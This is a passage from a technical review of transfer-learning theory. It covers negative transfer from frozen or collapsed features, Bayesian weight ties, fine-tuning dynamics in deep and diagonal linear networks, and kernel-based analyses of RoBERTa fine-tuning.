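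Whether this happens depends on the three coefficients, which the paper leaves unsolved. For nonnegative $c_2$ and $c_3$, the formula gives harm only if $c_1^2 > c_2c_3$. The conservation law above rules this out. It holds for any source sample, so the kernel always has a single spike of positive strength, along the coefficients $\hat\theta_S$ that source training actually found, and a single spike means $c_1^2 = c_2c_3$. (To illustrate the formula, the paper assumes particular coefficients that also satisfy this equation. Its plot shows an intermediate richness doing best, but with those coefficients the formula gives an error that never rises with richness.)

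In this linear model, limited source data weaken the benefit but cannot reverse it if target training runs to convergence. When the source labels are noiseless and $n_S<d$, $\hat\theta_S$ is the projection of $\theta_S$ onto the span of the source inputs. Its squared length is about $n_S/d$, and its squared alignment with $\theta_T$ is about $\rho^2 n_S/d$. In the running example with $\gamma_1=4.9$ and $n_S=d/2$, the squared alignment falls from 0.64 to 0.32, the spike falls from 4 to 2.6, and the error is 0.60. Noise in the source labels rotates the spike further from the target, but there is still only one spike, and a single useless direction increases the number of target examples needed by at most about one.

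Pretraining can harm nonlinear networks, perhaps because they can acquire many useless features at once. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained on a quadratic function of one direction in input space, $\mathrm{He}_2(\theta_S\cdot x)$, and then learned a cubic, $\mathrm{He}_3(\theta_T\cdot x)$, with an alignment of 0.8 between the two directions. ($\mathrm{He}_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$; polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated on standard Gaussian inputs.) When source data was plentiful, pretraining always helped, and richer pretraining helped more. But with few source examples, very rich pretraining gave a higher target error than no pretraining.

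### When the features collapse

Harm does occur in the linear model if source training leaves nothing in the kernel except the spike. This happens when the initial weights are vanishingly small. The hidden layer then has rank one, and a model trained on frozen features can only rescale the function that source training found. For $n_S\le d$, Lauditi and colleagues obtain a target error of

$$1-\rho^2\,\frac{n_S}{d}$$

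if the noise direction $u$ is unrelated to the target. The error does not depend on $n_T$, because a large sample determines the single remaining coefficient almost perfectly. A random start gives $1-n_T/d$, so frozen features do harm once $n_T$ exceeds $\rho^2 n_S$. With $\rho=0.8$ and $n_S = d/2$, that point is $n_T = 0.32d$.

*Features are fate* analyses the same collapse in linear networks of any depth, with unlimited source data. The error after training the last layer on $n_T$ examples with noise variance $\tau^2$ is

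$$1-\rho^2+\frac{\tau^2+1-\rho^2}{n_T-2}.$$

The constant part, $1-\rho^2$, is the squared length of the part of $\theta_T$ that the pretrained features cannot express. The rest falls as $1/n_T$ regardless of the input dimension, since the model must learn only one coefficient. For noiseless labels and $n_T<d$, pretraining increases the error compared with a random start when $n_T/d>\rho^2$. At $\rho=0.8$ and $n_T/d=0.8$, the error is about 0.36 with pretraining and 0.20 from a random start. A ridge penalty on the last layer increases the pretrained model's error further, because the penalty shrinks the one useful coefficient.

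An infinite spike on top of the original kernel gives an error of only 0.07 in the same case. The two limits differ because the original kernel, however small next to the spike, still lets training fit the other directions eventually, though this takes roughly $\chi$ times as long. A developer who stops training as soon as the spike direction has converged gets an error close to that of collapsed features, even when the kernel has full rank.

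Label noise can make even irrelevant features look useful. *Features are fate* finds that, near the error peak at $n_T = d$, collapsed features give lower error than training from scratch even at $\rho=0$, only because they restrict the model to one direction. The advantage disappears when the model trained from scratch has a suitable penalty.

The paper argues more broadly that task similarity should be measured through learned features. With Gaussian label noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and target data distributions grows with $\|\theta_T-\theta_S\|^2$. It is therefore largest at $\rho=-1$, even though the frozen features express the target function perfectly there. The paper proves that this and several other common distances between distributions can fail to predict whether transfer helps.

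For nonlinear features, the counterpart of $1-\rho^2$ is the mean square of the part of the target function outside the RKHS of the pretrained kernel. *Features are fate* tested this with two-layer ReLU networks. The target function was a network of 100 hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs, and the source function was the same network with some units removed. After training on the source function, a 1,000-unit model had a kernel nearly indistinguishable from that of the source function's units. Removing more units from the source function left a larger part of the target outside the RKHS.

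There is no theory for the error of the same network trained from scratch, so the paper measured it, finding that it fell as $n_T^{-1.18}$. Setting this curve equal to the predicted floor gives the sample size beyond which pretraining does harm. The prediction matched the experiments better as $n_T$ grew. In further runs, an intermediate amount of feature learning during source training removed the negative transfer entirely. This fits the linear picture, in which a useful kernel has a spike but also keeps its other directions.

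### Feature learning in both stages

If target training is also rich, it starts from the pretrained kernel and can add features that the kernel lacks. Lauditi and colleagues tested this case with ReLU networks of 20,000 hidden units, and the losses closely matched those predicted by the infinite-width equations.

One experiment separates the effect of the pretrained features from that of the pretrained function. The source task was a linear function of one direction, with $n_S=1000$, $d=100$ and $\gamma_1=1$, and the target was the square of that function, with only 100 examples. Pretraining lowered the target error. On Gaussian inputs, a linear function and its square are uncorrelated, so the source function is useless as a first approximation to the target. The benefit must therefore come from hidden units that already respond to the right direction. A larger $\gamma_2$ sped up early progress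 on the target but caused more forgetting of the source task, and an intermediate value gave the best balance.

Pretraining on a hard source task gave no benefit on an easy target. The source was a fifth-degree Hermite polynomial with 1,000 examples, and the target was a second-degree one with 600 examples and an alignment of 0.8. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to rapidly varying features that the simpler target doesn't need. Another possibility is that 1,000 examples were too few for the network to find the relevant direction, since high-degree polynomials are hard to learn by gradient descent.

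They also ran three experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, treated as regression problems:

| Source classes | Target classes | Training on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile | Airplane, truck | Frozen features | Richer pretraining lowered error when target data were scarce; the curves merged as they grew |
| Airplane, automobile (1,000 examples) | Airplane, truck | All layers, varying $\gamma_2$ | Pretraining mattered most with few target examples |
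| Automobile, bird (10,000 examples) | Ship, truck (200 examples) | All layers, varying $\gamma_2$ | Pretraining lowered error at every $\gamma_2$ |

The last row is the most convincing because the source and target share no classes. In that experiment the loss reached a minimum and then rose slightly, with and without pretraining, so early stopping still helped. The frozen-feature result agrees in one respect with the linear formula, where the benefit of a spike also shrinks as $n_T$ approaches $d$. None of the image experiments isolates the features as cleanly as the linear-to-quadratic one, because similar image classes may also share much of the function to be learned.

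### Bayesian networks of proportional width

Features can also transfer under the NTK scaling if the network is not too wide for its data. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, let the width grow in proportion to $n_S$ and $n_T$. Instead of following gradient descent, they draw the weights of a two-layer network from a Bayesian posterior, which favours weights that fit the data and have a small norm. The hidden weights $W_T$ of the target network are tied to those of a source network, $W_S$, by an extra factor in the posterior,

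$$e^{-\frac{\delta}{2}\|W_S-W_T\|^2},$$

while the output weights are free. With $\delta=0$ the target network learns from scratch, and as $\delta$ goes to infinity it keeps the source features frozen. Intermediate values imitate fine-tuning that stays near the start. Only the target network feels the tie, since in practice source training finishes before the target task is known.

The source data affect the target predictions through a kernel between source and target inputs. In this limit, learning only multiplies that kernel by a single number, which depends on the labels of both tasks. When the number is zero, source training has no effect on the target. Ingrosso and colleagues calculate this number using the replica method and assuming that sums over hidden units are Gaussian, so the result is not proven for nonlinear networks. The predicted errors agreed well with simulations on image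 tasks with 800 source and 100 target examples.

They built the source task by dividing several image classes into two groups for the network to tell apart, and the target task by replacing one class in each group. On handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, the error fell steadily as $\delta$ grew, so frozen features were best. On CIFAR-10, a narrower network did best at an intermediate $\delta$ and a wider one at a very large $\delta$. The best $\delta$ also varied on synthetic data, where it depended on how alike the tasks were. Freezing the features was best when the target replaced 10% of them. When it replaced half, freezing was no better than training from scratch, and only a moderate value of $\delta\approx1$ gave a slight improvement.

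The benefit disappears as the network gets wider. On the EMNIST tasks, at a width of about ten times $n_S$, or 8,000 units, the best choice of $\delta$ reduced the error by less than 2%. This agrees with Yang and Hu's result that a network in the NTK limit has no learned features to transfer. Narrower networks with $\delta\approx 1$ did better than the best untied network, which was infinitely wide, so the tie must carry information from the source task and not merely regularise the weights.

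Under the scaling that Lauditi and colleagues use, the benefit persists as networks get wider. In an appendix, they apply the same kind of tie to infinitely wide Bayesian networks with a fixed amount of data, where learning changes the kernel's shape as well as its size. With 400 MNIST digits as the source and 50 Fashion-MNIST clothing images as the target, both the tie and a higher richness made the kernel group the target images more clearly by label. The tie made little difference to the error in networks that were almost in the kernel regime on the target task.

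## Fine-tuning all layers of linear networks

Two networks can compute the same source function and still fine-tune differently. For example, two diagonal linear networks can both compute $x_1 + x_2$ with different factors. In the first, each coefficient is the product $1 \times 1$. In the second, the first coefficient is $1 \times 1$ and the second is $10 \times 0.1$. After training on one example with input $(1,1)$ and label 4, the first network has coefficients $(2, 2)$ and the second has about $(1.04, 2.96)$. Each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the squares of its two factors, so the $10 \times 0.1$ coefficient initially changes 50 times as fast as the other.

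### Depth and balanced weights

A deep linear network with $L$ layers computes $f(x) = x^\top W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L$, where the last layer $W_L$ is a vector. Its coefficients are $\beta = W_1 \cdots W_L$. Shachaf and colleagues assume that the weights are balanced before source training, which means that

$$W_j^\top W_j = W_{j+1} W_{j+1}^\top$$

for every pair of neighbouring layers. Gradient flow preserves these equations, so they still hold after pretraining and throughout fine-tuning. Random weights close to zero satisfy them approximately.

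Because $W_L W_L^\top$ has rank one, balance implies that $W_{L-1}$ has rank one too, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. All the layers have the same single nonzero singular value, $\|\beta\|^{1/L}$. After perfect source training, the first layer's output therefore depends only on the component of the input along $\theta_S$.

The fine-tuned coefficients follow in three steps:

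1. The gradient of $W_1$ is $X^\top$ times another matrix, so the columns of $W_1$ move only within the span of the target inputs. The part $P_\perp W_1$ keeps its pretrained value.
2. The later layers do change. Balance fixes the length of their product at $\|\beta\|^{(L-1)/L}$, and the direction of that product stays the same.
3. Fitting the labels exactly determines the part of $\beta$ inside the span, which must be $P_\parallel \theta_T$.

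Fine-tuning therefore ends at

$$\beta = \Big(\frac{\|\beta\|}{\|\theta_S\|}\Big)^{\frac{L-1}{L}} P_\perp \theta_S + P_\parallel \theta_T .$$

With $L = 1$ this is the projection identity for linear regression. With more layers, fine-tuning rescales the source component that the target data do not cover. The unknown length $\|\beta\|$ appears on both sides, but taking squared lengths gives an equation for it. In the limit of infinite depth, the solution is explicit:

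$$\beta = \frac{\|P_\parallel \theta_T\|}{\|P_\parallel \theta_S\|}\, P_\perp \theta_S + P_\parallel \theta_T .$$

The earlier two-dimensional example had $\theta_T = (2.4, 1.5)$, input variances 1 and 0.25, and the single target input $(1, 0)$. The table gives the risk after fine-tuning at three depths.

| Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | Infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
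| (4.8, 3) | 0.563 | 0.159 | 0 |
| (10, 1.5) | 0 | 0.141 | 0.325 |

The second start is twice the target. Fitting the example requires halving the first coefficient, and the infinitely deep network also halves the second, which recovers the target. The last start gave a single layer zero error because its second coefficient was already correct. Depth introduces an error by shrinking that coefficient from 1.5 to 0.36.

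### Direction and distance

If $\theta_T = \alpha\theta_S$ for some positive $\alpha$, the ratio of lengths in the infinite-depth formula is $\alpha$ for any target inputs. The infinitely deep network then learns the target perfectly from one example, as long as the example's input is not orthogonal to $\theta_S$. A single-layer network has a risk of $(1 - 1/\alpha)^2$ times the risk of training from zero. This factor is $1/4$ at $\alpha = 2$ and $9$ at $\alpha = 0.25$.

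This happens because the coefficients of a balanced network at first move as if the kernel were a multiple of $x \cdot x' + (L-1)(u \cdot x)(u \cdot x')$, where $u$ is the unit vector along $\theta_S$. This is the spiked kernel of the previous section, with spike strength $L-1$. A deeper network therefore rescales the source function more easily, relative to other changes.

For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, Shachaf and colleagues bound the risk at infinite depth. The main term is

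$$\Big(1 - \frac{n_T}{d}\Big)\,\Big\| \theta_T - \frac{\|\theta_T\|}{\|\theta_S\|}\,\theta_S \Big\|^2 ,$$

up to a factor close to 1. For a single layer, the same expression holds without the rescaling of $\theta_S$. A further term covers the error in estimating the ratio of lengths from a small sample. (The proof leaves out a cross term when it squares a sum, which a factor of 2 repairs.)

The bound now depends on the direction of the source vector but not its length. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the source and target vectors, the squared distance in the bound equals $2(1-\rho)\|\theta_T\|^2$, so pretraining should still do harm when $\rho$ is below the earlier threshold of $1/2$. Depth rescales the source vector to the length of the target, whereas the best scale in kernel regression was $\rho$ times that length. The rescaling factor is also always positive, so it cannot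 reverse the source vector. When the target points in exactly the opposite direction, infinite depth gives four times the risk of training from zero.

The infinite-depth limit overstates the effect at finite depth. Suppose that $\theta_T = 2\theta_S$, the inputs have equal variances and $n_T = d/10$. The ideal rescaling factor is 2, but solving the equation for $\|\beta\|$ gives about 1.11 with two layers and 1.37 with seven. The risk is about 20% lower with two layers than with one, and about 60% lower with seven.

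Experiments with finite networks show the same trend. Shachaf and colleagues set the target to $\alpha\theta_S$ plus a random vector about half as long as $\theta_S$, and trained on $d/10$ examples. Depth made no difference near $\alpha = 1$ and helped more as $\alpha$ grew. In a seven-layer network with nearly aligned tasks, lengthening the target vector raised the error much more than lengthening the source vector, whereas in a single layer the two changes would raise it by about the same amount.

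### Freezing the first layer

Developers often freeze the early layers of a pretrained model so that they don't overfit a small target sample. In a balanced linear network, this makes learning fail because of the feature collapse described in the previous section. No matter how many early layers we freeze, they pass on only the number $\theta_S \cdot x$, so the model can only rescale the source function.

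Shachaf and colleagues compared three two-layer linear networks on one target task: a pretrained network with a frozen first layer, a pretrained network with both layers trainable, and a network trained from scratch. The frozen network's loss stayed roughly constant as the target sample grew, while full fine-tuning needed less data than training from scratch. The initial weights were small but not exactly balanced, so the frozen layer could partly represent other directions. The frozen network still failed because those directions were so weak that the second layer learned them very slowly.

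The failure depends on the size of the weights before source training. Shachaf and colleagues suggest pretraining on several source tasks or starting from larger weights, such as those from standard Xavier initialization, which give every layer a higher rank. Larger initial weights would also break the balance that their formulas for full fine-tuning require.

### Diagonal networks with a reset output

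A single-output deep network with balanced weights can store only one direction. A diagonal network can store a separate feature for every input, which allows Anguita and colleagues to study how fine-tuning reuses some source features and drops others. Their network has two pathways, so that it can output zero without having zero weights:

$$\beta_i = v_i^+ w_i^+ - v_i^- w_i^- ,$$

with hidden weights $w$ and output weights $v$. Before source training, the two pathways have equal weights. Two numbers describe their size. The absolute scale is $c = w^2 + v^2$, and the relative scale is $\lambda = (w^2 - v^2)/c$, which runs from $-1$ (all the weight in the output layer) to 1 (all of it in the hidden layer).

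After source training has produced coefficients $\hat\theta_S$, a reset sets both output weights to a constant $\gamma$ and both hidden weights to the sum $w_i^+ + w_i^-$. The two pathways then cancel, and the network outputs zero. The source function is gone, and only the sizes of the hidden weights carry information about it. Writing $h_i$ for the hidden weight after the reset, we have

$$h_i^2 = c\,(1+\lambda)\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\hat\theta_{S,i}/c)^2}\Big).$$

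Fine-tuning now trains all the weights. Let $G_i$ be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_i$, accumulated over training. In ordinary linear regression from zero, $\beta_i$ would equal $G_i$. Here, with $\gamma = 0$, solving the equations of gradient flow gives

$$\beta_i = h_i^2 \sinh(2G_i).$$

The vector $G$ is always a weighted sum of the target inputs. At an exact fit, this is precisely the condition for $\beta$ to minimise a penalty whose derivative with respect to $\beta_i$ is $G_i = \tfrac12 \operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/h_i^2)$. Integrating gives the main theorem. Fine-tuning ends at the exact fit with the smallest $\sum_i q_{k_i}(\beta_i)$, where

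$$q_k(z) = \frac{\sqrt k}{4}\Big(1 - \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{4z^2}{k}} + \tfrac{2z}{\sqrt k}\operatorname{arcsinh}\tfrac{2z}{\sqrt k}\Big), \qquad \sqrt{k_i} = 2h_i^2 + 2\gamma^2 .$$

(The published theorem has $\gamma^2$ in place of $2\gamma^2$, but the paper's own derivation gives the version here. The two agree when $\gamma = 0$.)

Take $c = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$. In a direction whose source coefficient was 1, $h_i^2$ is 1.01 and the penalty on a target coefficient of 1 is 0.23. In a direction whose source coefficient was 0, $h_i^2$ is 0.02 and the penalty on the same target coefficient is 1.81. Suppose the network is trained on one target example in which both inputs equal 1 and the label is 1. Both directions then have the same $G_i$, so their coefficients are proportional to $h_i^2$: 0.98 for the first direction and 0.02 for the second. A linear model trained from zero would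 assign 0.5 to each.

The next table shows how the penalty on a unit coefficient depends on the two scales, again with a source coefficient of 1 and $\gamma = 0$.

| $c$ | $\lambda$ | Used direction | Unused direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

The scale of the weights before pretraining matters, as the last row shows. With large initial weights, source training is lazy. The hidden weights stay nearly equal in all directions, and almost nothing of the source task remains after the reset, as in Yang and Hu's result for the NTK limit.

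### The trade-off between reuse and sparsity

When $z$ is small compared with $\sqrt k$, the penalty is close to $z^2/(2\sqrt k)$ and favours spreading the signal over many coefficients, as ridge regression does. When $z$ is large, it is close to $\tfrac12|z|\,(\log(4|z|/\sqrt k) - 1)$, which grows almost in proportion to $|z|$ and favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. The source coefficient affects the penalty through $\sqrt k$, which divides the whole penalty when $z$ is small but appears only inside a logarithm when $z$ is large, so a penalty that strongly favours sparsity must depend weakly on pretraining.

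Anguita and colleagues make this precise with two exponents. The order of the penalty is the power of the target coefficient at which the penalty locally grows. It ranges from 1, which favors sparse solutions, to 2, which favors spread-out ones. The pretraining dependence is the corresponding power of the source coefficient and ranges from $-1$ to 0. They prove that the sum of the two exponents is always between 1 and 2. Full dependence, $-1$, therefore requires an order of 2, and an order of 1 rules out any dependence. For the used direction in the worked example, the order is 1.89 and the dependence is $-0.88$. Changing $\lambda$ to $-0.99$ changes them to 1.23 and $-0.23$.

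They distinguish four regimes, using "rich" for penalties that favour sparsity and "lazy" for those that do not:

| Regime | Where it occurs | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lambda$ near $-1$, small $\gamma$ | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small $c$, $\lambda$ near 1, small $\gamma$ | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/\lvert\hat\theta_{S,i}\rvert$ |
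| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large $c$ or large $\gamma$ | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ | Between the first two |

The second penalty applies only to directions that the source task used. In unused directions there is no source coefficient, and the penalty favours sparsity when $c$ and $\gamma$ are small.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had earlier derived the penalty for vanishing $c$ and $\lambda = 0$. They named the fourth regime "nested feature selection" because the target solution uses a small subset of the source features. They also analysed training on both tasks at once, approximating gradient descent by minimising the sum of squared weights, which gives the penalty $2\sum_i\sqrt{\theta_{S,i}^2 + \theta_{T,i}^2}$. A unit target coefficient adds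 2 to this penalty where the source coefficient is 0, but only 0.83 where it is 1. Joint training therefore also encourages reuse of source features, but they find that its nested regime is much narrower than that of fine-tuning.

### Why the relative scale matters

At $\lambda = -1$, the factor $1 + \lambda$ removes $\hat\theta_S$ from the penalty altogether. Anguita and colleagues explain that a negative $\lambda$ leaves the first layer comparatively small even after pretraining. For small $c$, however, solving the equations of source training points to the reset as the main cause. If the weights start at $w_0$ and $v_0$, and $g$ is the gradient accumulated on the source task, the two hidden weights become

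$$w^{\pm} = w_0\cosh g \pm v_0 \sinh g .$$

The reset adds the hidden weights $w^+$ and $w^-$, which leaves $2w_0\cosh g$ and cancels the part that grew from $v_0$. At $\lambda = -1$, $w_0$ is zero, so the sum is zero even though the network has learned the feature. For example, with $c = 0.01$ and a source coefficient of 1, the hidden weights after source training are 0.70 and $-0.70$. If the reset instead used $\sqrt{(w^+)^2 + (w^-)^2}$, the value of $h_i^2$ would be 0.99 at $\lambda = -1$ and 1.00 at $\lambda = 0$, and the relative scale would hardly matter.

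The trade-off between order and dependence follows from the shape of $q_k$, so it does not rely on this detail. But the detail does affect how strongly $\lambda$ moves a network along the trade-off, so a network without paired pathways could respond to the relative scale quite differently.

### Which target tasks favour each regime

The main experiments use $d = 5000$ inputs, of which the source task uses a random 10%. The table gives the approximate number of noiseless target examples needed to recover every coefficient exactly, calculated from the standard thresholds for recovering sparse vectors. It assumes Gaussian inputs, $\gamma = 0$, and a source task that uses exactly 500 inputs.

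| Nonzero target coefficients | $\lambda \to -1$ | $c \to 0$, $\lambda = 1$ | $c \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 500 as the source | 1,640 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 50 of the source's 500 | 310 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 500 new ones | 1,640 | 2,090 | 5,000 |

When the tasks share all their inputs, dependence on pretraining reduces the problem to 500 unknowns. When they share none, the same dependence is a disadvantage, because training must determine 500 irrelevant coefficients as well as the new ones. In the middle row, the first extreme exploits only sparsity and the second uses only the source task. A method that used both perfectly would need about 160 examples. The trade-off prevents fine-tuning from reaching that figure exactly, but an intermediate $\lambda$ can combine part of each advantage.

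Anguita and colleagues' error curves agree with this pattern. The setting closest to the rich, independent regime did best with no overlap, the lazy, dependent one did best with complete overlap, and the rich, dependent one did best when the target used a subset of the source inputs. In the lazy, independent regime, the target's sparsity made no difference and overlap did not help.

Those comparisons assume that source training recovers $\theta_S$ perfectly. The best $\lambda$ changes when there are fewer source examples than input dimensions. If $n_S/d$ is very small, $\lambda$ hardly matters, because source training has learned little that can be reused. At larger ratios below 1, a negative $\lambda$ can reduce the error even when the tasks overlap completely, because it lets fine-tuning correct features that source training learned badly. With perfect source training, a negative $\lambda$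 increased the error for completely overlapping tasks.

### What the replica step leaves unproved

The penalty is a theorem, on the assumption that gradient flow reaches an exact fit in both stages. The formula for the average error is not, because it uses the replica method. As $d$ grows with $n_T/d$ fixed, the method replaces the regression with a separate problem for each coefficient. Each estimate behaves as if it came from a single noisy measurement $y$ of the true coefficient, by minimising

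$$\frac{(y-\beta)^2}{2\vartheta} + q_k(\beta).$$

For noiseless labels, the variance of the measurement is $p\,d/n_T$, where $p$ is the average squared error per coefficient, so errors in the other coefficients act as noise in the estimate of each one. A second equation determines $\vartheta$, and the two equations are solved together numerically.

For the plain squared penalty, the equations can be solved by hand, giving an error of $(1 - n_T/d)\|\theta_T\|^2$, which matches the exact formula for equal eigenvalues. Mathematicians have confirmed replica predictions for sparse regression with an absolute-value penalty. For the family $q_k$ with penalties that vary between coefficients, Anguita and colleagues rely on the replica assumption and on simulations, in which networks with 5,000 inputs, trained with 14 random seeds, followed the predicted curves. The formula assumes independent random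 inputs, so it does not cover the effects of the data spectrum described in earlier sections.

### Keeping the source function

Resetting the output is natural when the target task needs a new classification layer, but it discards the signs of the source coefficients. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* keeps the source function and considers the limit in which the two factors of each coefficient have equal size. Fine-tuning to an exact fit then minimises a different penalty:

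- A coefficient that was zero at the start costs its absolute value.
- A coefficient that keeps its pretrained sign costs nothing, however much its size changes.
- A coefficient that switches sign costs twice its absolute value.

In ordinary linear regression, fine-tuning keeps the source values wherever the target data are uninformative. Here the penalty preserves only which coefficients are nonzero and their signs. Suppose $s$ of the target's $d$ coefficients are nonzero, and the pretrained starting point has the correct sign for all but $m$ of these and is zero everywhere the target is zero. Then about $s + m\log d$ noiseless examples are enough, whereas sparse regression without pretraining needs on the order of $s\log(d/s)$. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $m = 10$, these expressions are 192 and 461, ignoring constants.

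This property has a drawback, because there is also no penalty for keeping irrelevant coefficients inherited from the source. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, fine-tuning with noisy labels and early stopping finds all the relevant coefficients and adds no new irrelevant ones, but it may keep the inherited ones.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Anguita and colleagues tested how initial scale affects fine-tuning in ResNet-18. They pretrained on 49,000 images from 98 CIFAR-100 classes, then fine-tuned on the remaining two using varying numbers of examples. To imitate a change in $\lambda$, they multiplied the initial weights of the first layer and the first three of the four residual stages by a factor $\kappa$. Values of $\kappa$ below 1 improved accuracy on the target classes, but the ranking of these values was inconsistent and the differences between them were not statistically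 significant. Multiplying all the initial weights by a larger constant lowered target accuracy, as the theory predicts for large $c$. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped at intermediate sample sizes.

They also measured how many dimensions the network's internal representation occupied. In the last layer, fine-tuning reduced this number, and nearly all the remaining dimensions came from the pretrained representation, as we would expect if fine-tuning selects a subset of the source features. Lippl and Lindsey had produced a similar pattern and higher accuracy by shrinking all of a ResNet's weights after pretraining. Vision transformers showed the pattern without this change, and shrinking their weights did not help.

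The advantage of a small $\kappa$ persisted in three variations:

- Fine-tuning on two classes of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, which has less in common with the source images. Pretraining beat training from scratch at intermediate sample sizes.
- Training with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent, where the effect was slightly weaker.
- Pretraining on 60 classes and fine-tuning on 40.

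Another test trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, which replaces a number with its remainder after division by a modulus. Source training lasted a million steps and covered addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning lasted 32,000 steps on each of nine moduli: the same three, three that share prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97), and three that do not (49, 127 and 169). Over 25 random seeds per setting, shrinking the initial embedding weights generally lowered the validation error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, so the network probably reused features tied to the factors it had seen.

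These results show that the scale of the weights before pretraining affects fine-tuning in real architectures, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism. ResNet-18 has no paired pathways, so it cannot produce the cancellation behind the formula's dependence on $\lambda$. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output to a standard variance. Shrinking the weights of a normalised layer hardly changes the function but makes each gradient step larger relative to the weights, so part of the benefit could come from a higher effective learning rate. Anguita and colleagues acknowledge that optimiser dynamics may play a role, and that the image experiments do not control how many features the tasks share or how sparse they are.

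## Comparison with fine-tuning of real networks

The tests on ResNets and modular arithmetic did not examine whether a fixed kernel can describe fine-tuning. We can check this by computing the NTK at the pretrained weights, running kernel regression with it on the target examples, and comparing the result with ordinary fine-tuning.

### The kernel at the pretrained weights

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights trained to fill in missing words. It uses 14 text classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random samples of each size.

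The experiments used two kinds of fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer for the target classes. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds a phrase with a blank, such as "This is ___", to each input and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the pretrained output layer, and therefore the pretrained function.

With prompts, kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on most tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

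| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if the kernel reaches 90% of the fine-tuned performance, and the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks. A good kernel score shows that the pretrained gradients are useful features for the task, but not that fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, so they also examined the fine-tuned networks. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than twice their initial size on average. Eight tasks consistently met both criteria. These thresholds are lenient. A kernel whose entries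 all doubled would meet the second one, although the theory assumes that the kernel barely changes. The kernel description is also more likely to hold when the target sample is small, because the kernel changes less during training.

They argue that prompts help because a good prompt makes the target task a special case of the source task. They prove that if wider and wider pretrained networks come ever closer to solving the prompted task before any fine-tuning, then fine-tuning stays close to linear and the features stay fixed. This is the small-residual condition of Chizat and colleagues applied to a pretrained start. As expected, without the prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on some tasks where it had been within 3 points. The failed tasks in the table also have awkward prompts. The TREC prompt is only a colon, and the SNLI prompt puts "Maybe" ungrammatically between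 two sentences.

But a small residual can't fully explain when the kernel works. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was close to chance on RTE and three other sentence-pair tasks that the kernel solved, and well above chance on SNLI, where the kernel did badly. The kernel's success must also depend on which corrections its features make easy. Malladi and colleagues call the entailment results a mystery.

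The comparison extends to Adam, whose early updates are about the same size for every weight, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Malladi and colleagues prove that the matching kernel is $\nabla f(x)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$. This kernel isn't symmetric, which makes the regression hard to solve numerically, so they also tried a version with signs on both sides. With 64 examples per class, this version scored 89.1% on SST-2, where Adam scored 89.3%, and 82.0% on TREC, where Adam scored 92.6%. The kernel's successes and failures therefore follow much the same pattern as for stochastic gradient descent.

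They also use the kernel to explain why low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. One starts at zero and the other at random values, so the gradient for the matrix that starts at zero is a random projection of the gradient for the full matrix. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so with a large enough rank LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

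### A penalty towards the pretrained weights

*Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* acknowledges that ordinary fine-tuning is not always close to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tries to keep it close to linear by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. Its experiments use RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA. The table shows the results on SST-2, where the gap is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

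| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The strongest penalty cut the distance to about a ninth but narrowed the gap by only 39%, and weak penalties widened the gap. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and hardly changed accuracy, while a penalty of 50 lowered accuracy by 5 points. So a fairly strong penalty makes fine-tuning modestly closer to linear.

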